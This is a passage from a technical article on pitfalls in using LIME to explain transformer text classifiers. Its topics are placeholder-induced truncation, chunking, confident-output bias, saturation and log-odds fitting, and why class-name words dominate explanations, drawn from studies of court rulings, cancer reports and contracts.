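
Masking mode can avoid these problems if it replaces each masked word with a single token. Every other word then keeps its position, so the classifier never reads words 513 to 800 in any copy.

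The unread words then get weights close to zero, apart from sampling noise, so the user can measure the noise from these weights. With 5,000 copies and a residual spread of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.012, so the largest of the 288 unread weights would typically be around 0.035. A weight of 0.03 on a word the classifier did read is then indistinguishable from noise.

However, LIME's default placeholder, "UNKWORDZ", is not a single token for BERT. The package's source code pastes it into the text as ordinary characters and passes the resulting strings to the user's prediction function, which tokenizes them. The code posted by a GitHub user, smbslt3, in *Excessive Duplicated Sentences in LIME Text Output*, shows a typical function of this kind. It tokenizes each copy and cuts it at 512 tokens, so the truncation comes after the masking. (This user had replaced "UNKWORDZ" with an underscore.)

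A placeholder of several tokens makes the text longer. With a tokenizer that splits the placeholder into four tokens, a copy of the 800-word text with half its words masked would have 2,000 tokens, and the classifier would read only about the first quarter of it. Words near the limit in the original would be cut off in nearly every copy.

The next table shows the weight LIME would give a word that adds 0.30 whenever the classifier reads it.

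| Position of the word | Read in the original? | Deletion | One-token mask | Four-token placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 200 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 300 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 400 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 600 | No | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | No | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

With the four-token placeholder, LIME gives word 400 almost no weight, although deleting that word from the original text would lower the probability by 0.30. A researcher who saw many explanations like this might conclude that the classifier bases its decisions on the openings of documents, even though the placeholder caused the pattern.

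This can happen even when the original text is well within the limit. With four tokens per placeholder, any text of more than 128 words can overflow. A 230-word film review would overflow whenever LIME masked more than about 41% of its words.

Some tools make this mistake easy. DIANNA, a Python library of explanation methods, uses masking mode by default and splits the text with the classifier's own tokenizer, but it keeps "UNKWORDZ" unless the user chooses another placeholder, according to its *Source code for lime_text*. Users of the original package can avoid the problem by setting `mask_string` to the tokenizer's mask token, as ferret does automatically.

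### Truncating before LIME runs

The simplest remedy is to cut the text at the classifier's limit before giving it to LIME. The user tokenizes the text, finds the last token that fits (allowing for the special markers), and cuts the original string after it. The classifier should give the shortened text exactly the same probability as the full one, and a different probability means the cut is in the wrong place.

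After truncation, the text contains no unread words for deletion mode to bring in, and LIME has fewer weights to estimate. But truncation doesn't solve the problem of long placeholders. In our example, word 400 would still get a weight of about 0.01, because the four-token placeholders would still push it past the limit.

Truncating the text before running LIME gives an accurate account of what the classifier read, but users also need to know how much of the document it missed. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) notes that classifying only the first 512 tokens often works well, but that the key information sometimes comes later. A classifier that reads only the first two pages of a contract will miss an important clause on page nine, whichever explanation method is used.

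The same paper tests two ways of giving BERT more of the document. Both keep the first 512 tokens and add sentences from the document, up to another 512 tokens. One method chooses the sentences with TextRank, an algorithm that ranks sentences by importance, and the other chooses them at random.

Selecting sentences with TextRank or at random would complicate a LIME explanation. If TextRank runs again on every perturbed copy, deleting a word can change which sentences it selects, so the word's weight combines its effect on the classifier with its effect on the selection. With random selection, the classifier's output can change even if the text doesn't. A user could avoid both problems by selecting the sentences once, from the original text, and running LIME on those sentences.

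### Splitting the document into chunks

Another option is to split the document into chunks that fit within the limit. In *Food safety news events classification via a hierarchical transformer model*, Xiong, Tian and colleagues (2023) classify Chinese news reports by splitting each one into segments of about 500 characters and running BERT on every segment. A second transformer then combines the results with the headline and other important sentences, such as the first and last.

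Running LIME on this whole system would cover the entire report, but deleting a word from the first segment would still shift a little text from the second segment into it, and so on through the report. This is less harmful than truncation because the model still reads all the remaining text, but words near a boundary may be processed in a different context. A one-token mask would keep the boundaries fixed if the system split the text by tokens.

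The alternative is to explain each chunk separately and combine the word weights. How to combine them depends on how the classifier combines its outputs. If the document's probability is the average over $m$ chunks, the user divides each word's weight by $m$. If it is the maximum, only the chunk with the highest probability determines the prediction, although another chunk could become the highest when LIME removes words from that one. The system that Xiong and colleagues built has no such simple rule, because its second transformer can respond to combinations of segments.

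Explaining each chunk separately would also require fewer copies, and each copy would be shorter. By the rule from the previous section, two chunks of 400 distinct words need about half as many copies in total as one text of 800. But a separate explanation can't show that a statement in one chunk changes the meaning of something in another.

A classifier trained on whole documents or their openings can also make more mistakes on chunks. For example, the last third of a film review may begin in the middle of a sentence and never mention the film's title.

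### Does a longer window solve the problem?

Some transformers can read much longer texts. Longformer accepts up to 4,096 tokens and ModernBERT up to 8,192, so either could read our 800-token example in full. Because none of the text would be cut off, deleting words could not bring new ones into the model's input.

*Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court via case classification* (Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues, 2024) used Longformer to identify which legal precedents a court decision related to. The median decision had 1,019 words, and BERT would have cut off more than half of its words. Only 3% of decisions had more than 4,096 words, but 6% had more than 4,096 tokens, because Longformer's tokenizer splits long and rare words. Counting words therefore underestimates how many documents the classifier truncates.

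Tinarrage and colleagues ran LIME on this classifier, removing random words, and counted how often each word was among a document's top five. For a precedent about handcuffs, the Portuguese word for "handcuffs" made the top five in 66.1% of the documents. If they didn't truncate the texts first, LIME could have given weight to unread words in the longest decisions. Only 6% of documents were over the limit, so this could hardly affect the result for "handcuffs", but it could matter for "complaint", which made the top five in only 1.9%.

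Masking mode might have suited this classifier unusually well. Tinarrage and colleagues had replaced citations of the precedents in the training texts with mask tokens of the same total length, to prevent the classifier from relying on them. It had therefore been trained on text containing mask tokens, though far fewer than LIME would create.

Longformer processes long texts efficiently by letting most tokens attend only to their neighbours, while one special token attends to the whole text. When LIME deletes words, two distant words can end up close enough to attend to each other directly, which was impossible in the original text. Replacing each removed word with a one-token mask instead keeps the distant words apart.

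The main drawback of a longer window is the extra computation, because a longer text needs more copies and each copy takes longer to classify. Longformer took about 78 milliseconds per document on the hardware Tinarrage and colleagues used, with every document padded to 4,096 tokens. At that speed, 5,000 copies would take about 6.5 minutes and 50,000 would take over an hour.

Sorting the documents by length, to avoid unnecessary padding, reduced the time to 53 milliseconds. Sorting could also speed up deletion mode, because its copies vary in length, but not masking mode, where every copy is as long as the original.

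A simpler classifier may avoid the problem altogether. A linear support vector machine on TF-IDF vectors matched or beat Longformer's F1 score on four of the five precedents that Tinarrage and colleagues studied. It has no length limit, and its weights show directly which words it uses, so nobody needs to run LIME on it. (The comparison may be a little unfair to Longformer, which had been pre-trained on English and had to learn from Portuguese texts.)

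### Length limits chosen by researchers

To save computation, some researchers test only short texts, as Burger and Walter did when they compared attacks on LIME's explanations.

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) used documents of 50 to 150 tokens. To match SHAP's running time, it limited LIME to 1,000 copies for detectors based on RoBERTa and 500 for DetectGPT, a slower detector. The faults described above don't arise in this study because the texts fit easily within RoBERTa's limit and the study used the detector's own mask token. But people also use such detectors on essays of several hundred words, where LIME could do worse with so few copies.

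Miok and colleagues cut their hospital records at 1,024 tokens, an eighth of what ModernBERT can read, and give no reason. They trained the classifier with this limit, so a LIME explanation of the first 1,024 tokens would cover all the text the classifier used. Their findings about LIME may not apply to a classifier that reads longer records in full.

Leaving out long documents can also change the mix of classes. Suppose a researcher has 200 hospital records, half of them from long stays, and excludes records longer than 1,000 tokens. Longer stays probably produce longer records, so the limit might remove 60 of the long-stay records and only 10 of the others. Long stays would then make up 31% of the explained records instead of 50%, and a chart of the most frequently highlighted words would mostly reflect how the classifier recognises short stays.

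Truncating the records keeps every patient in the sample but removes the ends of the longest ones. If doctors write the discharge plan last, its words will rarely appear in the chart, even if they would have helped a classifier that could read them.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues instead kept their long cancer reports and made 50,000 copies of each. Few researchers have the computing power to do this for every document, but many could do it for a small random sample of the long ones. Explaining 20 long documents with 50,000 copies each takes a million runs of the classifier, the same number as explaining 200 documents with the default 5,000.

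## What is missed when only the most confident outputs are explained?

A researcher who explains only a classifier's most confident outputs learns little about why its predictions are sometimes uncertain or wrong. This "confident-output bias" can mean three things. The researcher may explain only the most probable class and ignore the runner-up, or may choose only documents that the classifier labels with high confidence. The third problem is saturation, where the probability flattens near 0 or 1. This distorts the word weights even when the researcher has chosen classes and documents well.

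LIME can explain any class of any document, so the user chooses which classes and documents to explain. Saturation comes from the classifier's softmax function, but it affects the explanation because LIME fits probabilities by default.

### The winner and the runner-up

By default, the LIME package's text explainer explains only class 1, while its image explainer covers the five most probable classes. The function that returns the word list also defaults to class 1, so a user who sets `top_labels` still has to specify the class when reading the results.

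Setting `top_labels` to 2 makes LIME explain the two most probable classes. This needs no extra runs of the classifier, which already returns a probability for every class on every perturbed copy of the text. LIME only has to fit one more linear model.

An explanation of one class compares that class with all the others combined. *LIMETREE* (2025) points out that if a class has a probability of 0.5 or less, that number alone doesn't show whether another class has a higher one. The word weights have the same limitation. Suppose a news classifier gives an article a 0.50 probability of being science, 0.45 of being business, and 0.05 of being world news or sport. The word weights below are invented.

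| Word | Weight for science | Weight for business | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| laboratory | 0.20 | −0.17 | 0.37 |
| shares | −0.12 | 0.30 | −0.42 |

"Drug" has the largest weight for science, but it supports business nearly as much. It mainly rules out world news and sport. "Laboratory" is the word that favours science over business, and "shares" is the main reason the classifier nearly chose business.

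The last column is itself a LIME explanation. Word weights are linear in the classifier's output, so subtracting one class's weights from another's gives the weights LIME would find for the difference between the two probabilities. This works only if both surrogates contain the same words. The package selects words for each class separately, so the user should request every word before subtracting.

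### One tree for several classes

*LIMETREE* replaces the separate linear models with a single decision tree. The tree splits the perturbed copies by whether they contain a particular feature, such as a word or a segment of an image. Each leaf holds the average probabilities of all the explained classes for the copies in it. In the news example, one branch might show that business becomes more probable than science when "laboratory" is removed. The method keeps adding splits until the average squared difference between the tree's outputs and the classifier's falls below a level the user sets.

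One version of LIMEtree then replaces the averages in each leaf with the classifier's exact output on the copy in that leaf that has lost the fewest features. This makes the tree match the classifier exactly on those copies, but to match it on every copy, the tree may need $2^d$ leaves for $d$ features. That is 32 leaves for a passage divided into five sentences but over a million for 20 separate words, so LIMEtree works better with sentences as features than with words.

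The experiments used images and tables, not text. On the top three classes, the basic version of LIMEtree matched the classifier more closely than LIME did, with about two-thirds of LIME's complexity. In a pilot study, eight people used both methods to judge how the presence of one object in an image, such as a cat, affected the classifier's confidence in another, such as a dog. They answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree, yet all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use and LIMEtree difficult or very difficult. This suggests people can misread LIME's charts without noticing, although eight participants are too few to establish it.

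### Reports that a cancer classifier declined to label

The cancer-report classifier that Dhaubhadel and colleagues studied shows how much a researcher can miss by choosing only documents that the model classifies confidently. The classifier can abstain, or return no answer. The team trained and tested it on 1.04 million pathology reports, and one of its five tasks was to identify a tumour's histology, or tissue type, from 599 classes.

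For each task, the network has an extra output for abstaining. Let $q$ be the probability of abstaining, $p_i$ the probability of class $i$, and $t_i$ a number that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For each report, training minimises

$$(1-q)\left(-\sum_i t_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-q}\right) + \alpha \log\frac{1}{1-q}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, and it shrinks as $q$ rises. The second term penalizes abstaining. Training adjusts $\alpha$ until the classifier reaches a target accuracy on the reports it labels.

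The classifier's accuracy on histology was 78.6% without abstention. With abstention, it reached 97.45%, meeting the 97% target, but the classifier labelled only about 22% of the reports. The abstention rate varied widely between tumour types.

| Tumour type | Share of reports without an answer |
|---|---|
| Lung: adenocarcinoma | 87.8% |
| Lung: squamous cell | 77.1% |
| Lung: small cell | 58.7% |
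| Lung: non-small cell | 99.2% |
| Breast: ductal | 60.2% |
| Breast: mixed ductal and lobular | 94.1% |

Explaining only the labelled reports would therefore change the mix of diseases. Small cell carcinoma accounts for about 13% of the lung reports in the dataset but, if these abstention rates hold throughout, about 32% of the labelled ones. The classifier never predicted the non-small cell class when it could abstain, so no explanation of a labelled report can show which words would lead to that prediction.

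However, labelled reports don't necessarily have probabilities close to 1. Dhaubhadel and colleagues show one correct prediction with a probability of 0.68 and one wrong prediction with 0.57, and the classifier did not abstain on either. Choosing reports by whether the classifier abstained is therefore different from choosing them by a probability cutoff.

### What the abstained reports contained

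Dhaubhadel and colleagues also explained the abstained reports, using the class with the highest probability after "abstain". They used gradients instead of LIME, which needed about 50,000 copies of each report. They added up each word's scores within a report and looked for patterns across about 13,000 reports. They used at most 1,000 reports for each combination of correct and predicted class to stop common classes from dominating.

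Some errors looked like label noise because the words in the report all supported the predicted class, but the cancer registry had recorded a different one. The registry may have relied on other documents, since every report about a tumour received the same label, whatever the report contained. Other reports had conflicting evidence, such as "squamous" in one place and "non-small cell" in another. A manual check of all 29 labelled reports that the classifier had wrongly called squamous cell carcinoma supported this division.

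The classes also overlap. Adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are both types of non-small cell carcinoma, but the training treated all three as unrelated alternatives. A report can therefore contain correct evidence for two classes when the dataset allows only one label per report. Some breast cancer reports, by contrast, contained none of the words that identify a tumour type. The classifier still labelled many of them correctly as ductal carcinoma, probably because that class is common.

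The labelled reports already contained some of these problems. The abstained reports added many more wrong predictions, all the combinations of conflicting evidence between two classes, and the entire non-small cell class. This is good evidence that a sample of labelled reports misses some of a classifier's errors. The classifier was a convolutional network, so a transformer might make different errors on the same reports. Dhaubhadel and colleagues haven't tested whether fixing the problems they found improves the classifier.

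### Words that lower the classifier's confidence

In an early study of transformers, *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) looked directly for the words that make BERT's and RoBERTa's predictions uncertain on film reviews, toxic comments and politicians' tweets. They defined "uncertain words" as those that count most strongly against the predicted class. In one film review, removing "dreadful" and "hard" raised the predicted probability of "positive" from 0.69 to 0.93.

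The study used two methods other than LIME. One deletes each word separately from the original text, and the other averages a word's effect over 200 random subsets of the other words. The study collected the most important and the most uncertain words from film reviews classified by RoBERTa, then measured which words were associated with each predicted class. "Not" and "no" stood out among the uncertain words but not among the important ones. "Great" was an important word in positive predictions and an uncertain word in negative ones.

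Chen and colleagues suggest that negations cause uncertainty but that the classifier may not use them to make its predictions. This is too strong, because a word that lowers the probability of the predicted class helped determine that probability. The comparison also covers only the five most prominent words in each group, so negations could still rank lower among the important words.

In a test with crowd workers, 71% wanted to see uncertain words as well as important ones. The workers were usually better at predicting whether removing the uncertain words would raise the classifier's confidence than at guessing its prediction from the important words. But the researchers had chosen the uncertain words because removing them raises confidence, so workers who always answered "yes" would have done well.

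LIME gives negative weights to words that make the explained class less likely. A top-ten list can include these words, but it will omit a moderately negative "not" if ten positive words have larger absolute weights. Users can avoid this by requesting all the weights and listing the most positive and most negative words separately.

### How saturation hides a word's effect

Log-odds are a way of measuring evidence that doesn't flatten near 0 or 1. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are

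$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and with two classes the log-odds are the difference between the two logits. If a word adds 2 to the log-odds of the predicted class, removing it lowers that class's probability by an amount that depends on how confident the classifier was.

| Log-odds with the word | Probability with the word | Probability without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
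| 6 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.381 |

The word contributes the same evidence in every row, but its effect on the probability is about 25 times larger in the last row than in the first. Words that count against a confident prediction are just as hard to see. Removing "dreadful" and "hard" from the film review raised the log-odds by about 1.8. The same increase would raise a probability of 0.998 by only about 0.002.

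Calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right, also changes these effects. Chen and colleagues calibrated their classifiers by dividing the logits by a constant. If that constant is 2, log-odds of 6 become 3, and the word's contribution falls from 2 to 1. Removing the word then lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.881, nearly five times the drop before calibration, even though calibrating this way doesn't change the predicted class of any text.

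### Why heavy deletion changes the picture

LIME doesn't directly measure the small drop in the first row, because most of its copies are missing many words. Suppose a long review has three favourable words that each add 2 to the log-odds of "positive", and its other words have no effect. The full review has log-odds of 6 and a probability of 0.998. A copy that keeps only one favourable word has a probability of 0.881, and removing that word lowers it to 0.5.

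We calculate the resulting weight by averaging a word's effect over the copies, as we did for phrases. With the default kernel, a large number of copies and no ridge penalty, each favourable word gets a weight of 0.11, seven times the drop that removing the word from the actual review would cause. More than half of the weight comes from copies missing both of the other favourable words, and only about 6% comes from copies that keep both.

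Now suppose that another long review has the same three favourable words and three unfavourable ones, which each subtract 2. Its log-odds are 0.

| | Confident review | Undecided review |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Drop from removing one favourable word | 0.016 | 0.38 |
| LIME's weight for that word | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| LIME's weight if fitted to log-odds | 2.00 | 2.00 |

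LIME greatly overstates the word's effect on the confident review and understates it on the undecided one. The overstatement is useful in practice, because sampling noise could easily hide a weight of 0.016 in a long text, while 0.11 is much easier to detect. But the 0.11 mostly reflects the word's effect in reviews that have already lost much of their favourable evidence, not the change that would follow from deleting it from the original review.

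Which number to use depends on the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the choice of neighbourhood as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent nearby cases. A reader needs the 0.016 to judge whether a small edit would change the prediction, but may find the 0.11 more useful for identifying which words supply the evidence.

Filling the gaps in LIME's altered copies keeps more of them in the flat region, where the predicted probability stays high. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) compares ordinary LIME with a version that fills the removed parts of an image with realistic content. In the examples shown, the probability of the predicted class stayed high for the filled-in images and dropped sharply only when a distinctive feature disappeared. The heatmaps were also more localised and varied less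 between runs. These examples came from the 100 images where the new version had the greatest advantage in consistency, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the benefit usually is.

### Fitting log-odds instead of probabilities

The last row of the table suggests an alternative, which is to fit the surrogate to log-odds. Nanavati and Prasad (2023), in *CLIMAX*, do this in one version of their method by changing only the target in LIME's objective:

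$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(\ell_i - \beta \cdot z_i)^2, \qquad \ell_i = \ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the classifier's probability for copy $i$, as before. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which explains the outputs of language models, also fits its linear surrogates to log-odds, on the grounds that they are a more natural target for a linear model. A linear model can predict any number, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

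In the two invented reviews, the log-odds are an exact sum of word effects, so the surrogate recovers a weight of 2 for the favourable word in both. A transformer's log-odds won't be an exact sum, so the surrogate can still misrepresent phrases such as "not good", where one word changes the effect of another.

The experiments in *CLIMAX* provide little evidence about log-odds fitting on its own, because the version that gave the most consistent explanations used a different objective and sampling method. The paper's consistency tests used random forests on tabular data, and its text examples used TF-IDF vectors rather than a transformer. Nanavati and Prasad argue that their method explains why the classifier did not choose the other class, because it uses both classes' probabilities. But with two classes, each probability determines the other, so using both adds no information.

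With more than two classes, the user can fit $\ln(p_A/p_B)$, where $A$ is the most probable class and $B$ the runner-up. This equals the difference between their logits, so the weights show which words favoured one class over the other. Fitting a single logit would be a mistake, because a word that raises every logit by the same amount could get a large weight without changing any of the probabilities.

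Log-odds are harder to read than probabilities. A weight of 2 means that the word multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and most readers can't easily judge from that how much the word matters. Moving from 0.999 to 0.9999 is also about the same change in log-odds as moving from 0.50 to 0.91, roughly 2.3 units, so a few copies with extreme outputs can strongly influence the surrogate's fit. Rounding can produce a probability of exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds, so it is safer to calculate log-odds from the network's logits.

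A reasonable compromise is to rank words by their log-odds weights and then show how deleting each listed word from the original text changes the probability. For ten words, this takes only ten more runs of the classifier. The reader might see, for example, that "superb" has a weight of 2 and that deleting it lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.982.

### Which documents should a researcher explain?

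It makes sense to start with confident outputs because the documents usually contain clear evidence, so a strange explanation is more likely to expose a mistake in the LIME setup or a clue that the classifier shouldn't be using. Fewer of the predictions are wrong, and the researcher spends less time on mislabelled examples. But explaining only confident outputs is risky, especially since those documents may also be the most likely to name their class outright.

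A random sample has nearly the same problem if the classifier is usually confident. In an invented example, a researcher has a two-class test set of 2,000 documents and can explain only 80 of them.

| Probability of the predicted class | Documents | Errors | Expected documents in a random sample of 80 | Expected errors in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 80 | 32 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 120 | 24 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
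| 0.90 to 0.99 | 200 | 12 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.99 | 1,600 | 16 | 64.0 | 0.6 |

The random sample would contain only three or four errors, and often no confident ones. If the researcher instead draws ten correct and ten wrong predictions at random from each probability band, the 80 explanations will include 40 errors, ten of them made with a probability above 0.99. At LIME's default setting, each sample takes 400,000 runs of the classifier.

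The balanced sample no longer represents the test set, so any overall figure needs weighting. In the top band, each correct prediction in the sample stands for about 158 documents and each error for 1.6. Without weighting, a chart of the most common words would greatly overrepresent rare mistakes.

When a classifier has many classes, the gap between the two highest probabilities is a better measure of indecision than the highest probability alone. The researcher should explain the top two classes when the gap is small, and both the predicted and the correct class when the prediction is wrong. If the classifier can abstain, the researcher should group the documents on which it abstains separately and explain the class it would otherwise have chosen. The researcher should also read the confident errors in full, because some may be correct predictions on mislabeled documents.

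The LIME package includes a tool for choosing documents, `SubmodularPick`. By default it explains a random sample of 1,000 documents and selects five explanations that together cover many of the important words. These five give a quick overview of the classifier's vocabulary, but the tool doesn't select for errors or low confidence. With 5,000 copies per document, it also runs the classifier five million times, more than twelve times as often as the balanced sample requires.

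## Why does LIME so often pick words from the class's own name?

LIME often picks a word from the class's own name because the classifier relies on that word. But researchers can make such words look more important than they are by explaining only confident predictions or by counting which words appear in the most explanations. Words from the class's name or definition fill most of LIME's lists in a study of court rulings but are rare in a study of hospital reports.

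### Words from the text of a precedent

Tinarrage and colleagues trained Longformer, a transformer, to recognise rulings of Brazil's Supreme Court that cite a particular binding precedent. A binding precedent is a short rule that lower courts must follow, and its text in effect defines the class. Precedent 11, for example, permits handcuffs only when a prisoner resists or there is a well-founded fear of escape or danger.

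They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of five precedents. The table shows the words that were most often among LIME's top five in favour of "yes", and the share of rulings in which each word made the top five. Italics mark words that don't appear in the precedent's text in any form.

| Precedent | Most frequent words in LIME's explanations |
|---|---|
| 11 (handcuffs) | algemas (handcuffs) 66.1%, algemado (handcuffed) 22.3%, algemados (handcuffed, plural) 4.6%, *despacho* (procedural ruling) 4.0%, *reclamação* (complaint) 1.9% |
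| 14 (access to evidence) | acesso (access) 26.3%, *autos* (case records) 19.9%, *criminal* 17.0%, *inquérito* (inquiry) 16.4%, defesa (defence) 13.4% |
| 17 (interest on state debts) | juros (interest) 53.5%, precatório (court-ordered payment) 41.8%, moratórios (for late payment) 19.2%, precatórios (plural) 18.9%, mora (delay) 17.5% |
| 26 (prison regimes) | criminológico (criminological) 44.5%, regime 36.2%, *SP* (São Paulo) 19.4%, exame (examination) 15.4%, *geral* (general) 11.3% |
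| 37 (public salaries) | isonomia (equal treatment) 32.7%, vencimentos (salaries) 13.2%, *2015* 9.0%, *magistratura* (judges) 8.6%, aumentar (to increase) 8.5% |

Twelve of the 25 words appear in the precedents exactly, and another four are closely related forms. Most of the other nine reflect how people used the precedents. Many cases citing Precedent 11 were complaints that the court dismissed on procedural grounds, and São Paulo was the centre of the dispute over Precedent 26. "Geral" comes from the title of the prosecutor general or that office, which 58.9% of the rulings on Precedent 26 mention. The word "2015" matches a year when temporary teachers brought a wave of claims. Tinarrage and colleagues had removed dates from the texts, so it may come from the number of a law or case.

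The overlap is even greater for three simpler, non-transformer classifiers in the same study: a support vector machine, logistic regression and a random forest, all trained on TF-IDF vectors. The researchers could read the importance of each word directly from these models without using LIME. Of the 25 most important words that the three had in common, 20 were in the precedents or closely related to words there. This involved no deletion of words, so the words really do separate the classes, and LIME's way of altering texts can't be the main reason for the pattern.

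A plain keyword search confirms this. Searching for "algemas" or "algemado" identified rulings on Precedent 11 with an F1 score of 91.6, compared with 95.1 for Longformer. But Longformer didn't depend entirely on these words. The search found 71 of the 83 relevant test rulings (85.5%) and Longformer found 77 (92.8%), so Longformer must have recognised at least six that the search missed.

Tinarrage and colleagues also applied the classifiers to a collection of 634,068 rulings. About 91% of the rulings that Longformer assigned to Precedent 11 contained one of the two search words, but it left out 242 of the 1,056 rulings that contained one. Some rulings mention handcuffs only because they cite an earlier decision. Longformer appears to have relied heavily on the word while also using its context.

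### Hospital reports and contract clauses

In *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) sorted reports of patient-safety incidents in maternity units into seven event types. RoBERTa, a transformer, turned each report into a vector, and a support vector machine classified the vector. This table lists the words LIME highlighted most often for each type.

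| Event type | Words from the type's name | Other frequent words |
|---|---|---|
| Care coordination or communication | none | delayed, follow, not, patient, requested |
| Laboratory test | lab | collection, labels, results, specimen |
| Medication related | medication | doses, orders, patches, pitocin |
| Errors or omissions in assessment, diagnosis and monitoring | none | late, patient, till, warning, was |
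| Maternal | none | baby, hemorrhage, hysterectomy, pumping, stable |
| Equipment or devices | none | faulty, instruments, malfunctioning, notified, trays |
| Supplies | none | available, needed, OR, sterile, vendor |

Only "lab" and "medication" repeat the name of their class, though many of the other words are clearly on topic. LIME can list a class-name word only if it appears in the documents, and hospital staff describing an incident have little reason to write "care coordination" or "omission".

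For each of 126 test reports, two graduate students judged whether any highlighted word was relevant to the predicted type. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.83) and found at least one relevant word in 93 reports. The classifier was right on 84% of those 93 reports, but on only 52% of the other 33.

Chen, Cohen and colleagues conclude that staff should examine predictions more carefully when the highlighted words look irrelevant. This is sensible, but part of the gap is probably due to the test itself, since a report wrongly classified as "medication related" is less likely to contain words about medication than one that belongs there. Relevant words don't guarantee a correct prediction either, as they appeared in 15 of the 31 errors. In one error, the classifier chose "medication related" for a report about equipment, and LIME highlighted "pitocin" (a drug) and "pump".

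Class-name words were more prominent in *Contrast Is All You Need* (Kilic, Bex and Gatt, 2023), which classified contract provisions with LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts. The paper compared ordinary fine-tuning with SetFit, which first trains the network on pairs of texts from the same class or different classes. For the class "Adjustments", LIME gave positive weights to "adjustments", "shares", "dividend" and "stock" with both classifiers. For "Authority", the shared words included "authority", "power", "execute" and "binding". LIME's lists also contained stop words (very common words such as "the").

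This evidence is weaker than the court study's. Kilic and colleagues examined only two of the dataset's 100 classes and made 25 perturbed copies per explanation, so some of the ten words in each list probably appeared because of sampling noise. "Adjustments" and "authority" are plausible clues to their classes, but the experiment can't show how often a class's name would appear with a reasonable number of copies.

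### Five possible causes

Several causes can put words from a class's name at the top of LIME's lists, and they can act together. Each would lead to different results, which researchers can check.

| Possible cause | What we should find if it is at work |
|---|---|
| The classifier relies on the word | Masking the word in ordinary documents lowers the probability much more than masking other words |
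| Somebody assigned the labels by keyword | Nearly every document in the class contains the word, and people who label the documents by their meaning often disagree |
| A single word survives LIME's deletions better than a phrase | The name outranks the words of a phrase, although deleting the whole phrase from the original matters just as much |
| The researcher explained only confident predictions | The name appears much less often in explanations of uncertain predictions |
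| The researcher counted words over many documents | The name leads the overall chart, but rarer words have larger weights in the documents that contain them |

If the labels come from a keyword rule, both LIME and the classifier can work perfectly and still mislead. Suppose a researcher labels every contract clause that contains "authority" as an Authority clause. A classifier that learns this rule will score 100% on test data labelled the same way, and LIME will correctly highlight "authority". The fault is in the dataset, because the score measures agreement with the rule instead of understanding of contracts. Masking the word would lower accuracy whether or not the labels came from a keyword rule, so only having people relabel the clauses can reveal the problem.

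The court study comes close to this case. Tinarrage and colleagues labelled the rulings by searching for citations of each precedent, then masked those citations. The masking seems to have worked, because none of LIME's lists contains "súmula" or "vinculante", the Portuguese words for "binding precedent". But a ruling that cites a precedent will often also quote or paraphrase it, which would leave the words of the definition in the text.

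LIME's deletions also favour single keywords over phrases. A copy that has lost half its words may still contain "handcuffs", but it probably won't contain all of "well-founded fear of escape", and LIME divides the effect of a phrase among its words. Mihaila and colleagues describe deletion-based methods as prone to isolating single words. In deletion mode, repetition also helps a keyword, because a word that a ruling uses twelve times gets the combined effect of all twelve uses, while the evidence for a point made in a dozen different expressions is spread over a dozen weights.

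### How selecting confident documents inflates the name

Suppose a class has 100 documents, and 40 of them contain its name. The classifier gives all 40 a probability above 0.95, as well as 10 of the other 60.

| | Contain the name | Lack the name | Share with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.95 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Probability of 0.95 or less | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| All documents | 40 | 60 | 40% |

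A researcher who explains only the 50 confident predictions will find the class name in 80% of the documents, twice its share of the whole class. If LIME highlights the name whenever it is present, the classifier will appear to depend on it usually. The researcher will see no explanations for the other 50 documents, where the classifier had to use something else. Explaining 20 documents drawn at random from each half would bring the expected share back to 40%.

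Selection makes the name look more common than it is, but the example doesn't show whether the name causes the classifier's confidence. Documents that name their subject may also be clearer in other ways. The researcher could test this by masking the name in the 40 documents that contain it. If about seven stayed above 0.95, the rate would match the 10 in 60 among documents without the name, and the name would account for most of the difference between the two groups. If 38 stayed above 0.95, the name would have had almost no effect on the classifier's confidence in them.

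This kind of selection can't explain the lists from the court rulings or the hospital reports, because both studies counted LIME's words over all the documents in a class, not just those classified with high confidence.

### Counting favours words that recur

However, both studies counted words over many documents. LIME chose up to five words for each ruling, so the percentages for a precedent could add up to 500%. The five words listed for Precedent 11 total only 98.9%. If every ruling had five highlighted words, the listed words would fill about one of the five places on average, and the other four would go to words that each made the top five in no more than 1.9% of rulings. For each of the five precedents, the listed words fill between 14% and 30% of the available places.

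The precedent's own words therefore dominate the table partly because they recur from one ruling to the next. The other words could be real evidence specific to each case, such as a name or an unusual argument, or they could be sampling noise, since many of the rulings are long. The table doesn't show which.

The LIME package's tool for selecting representative documents has a similar preference. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to give a higher score to words that explain many documents. They define the overall importance of word $j$ as

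$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

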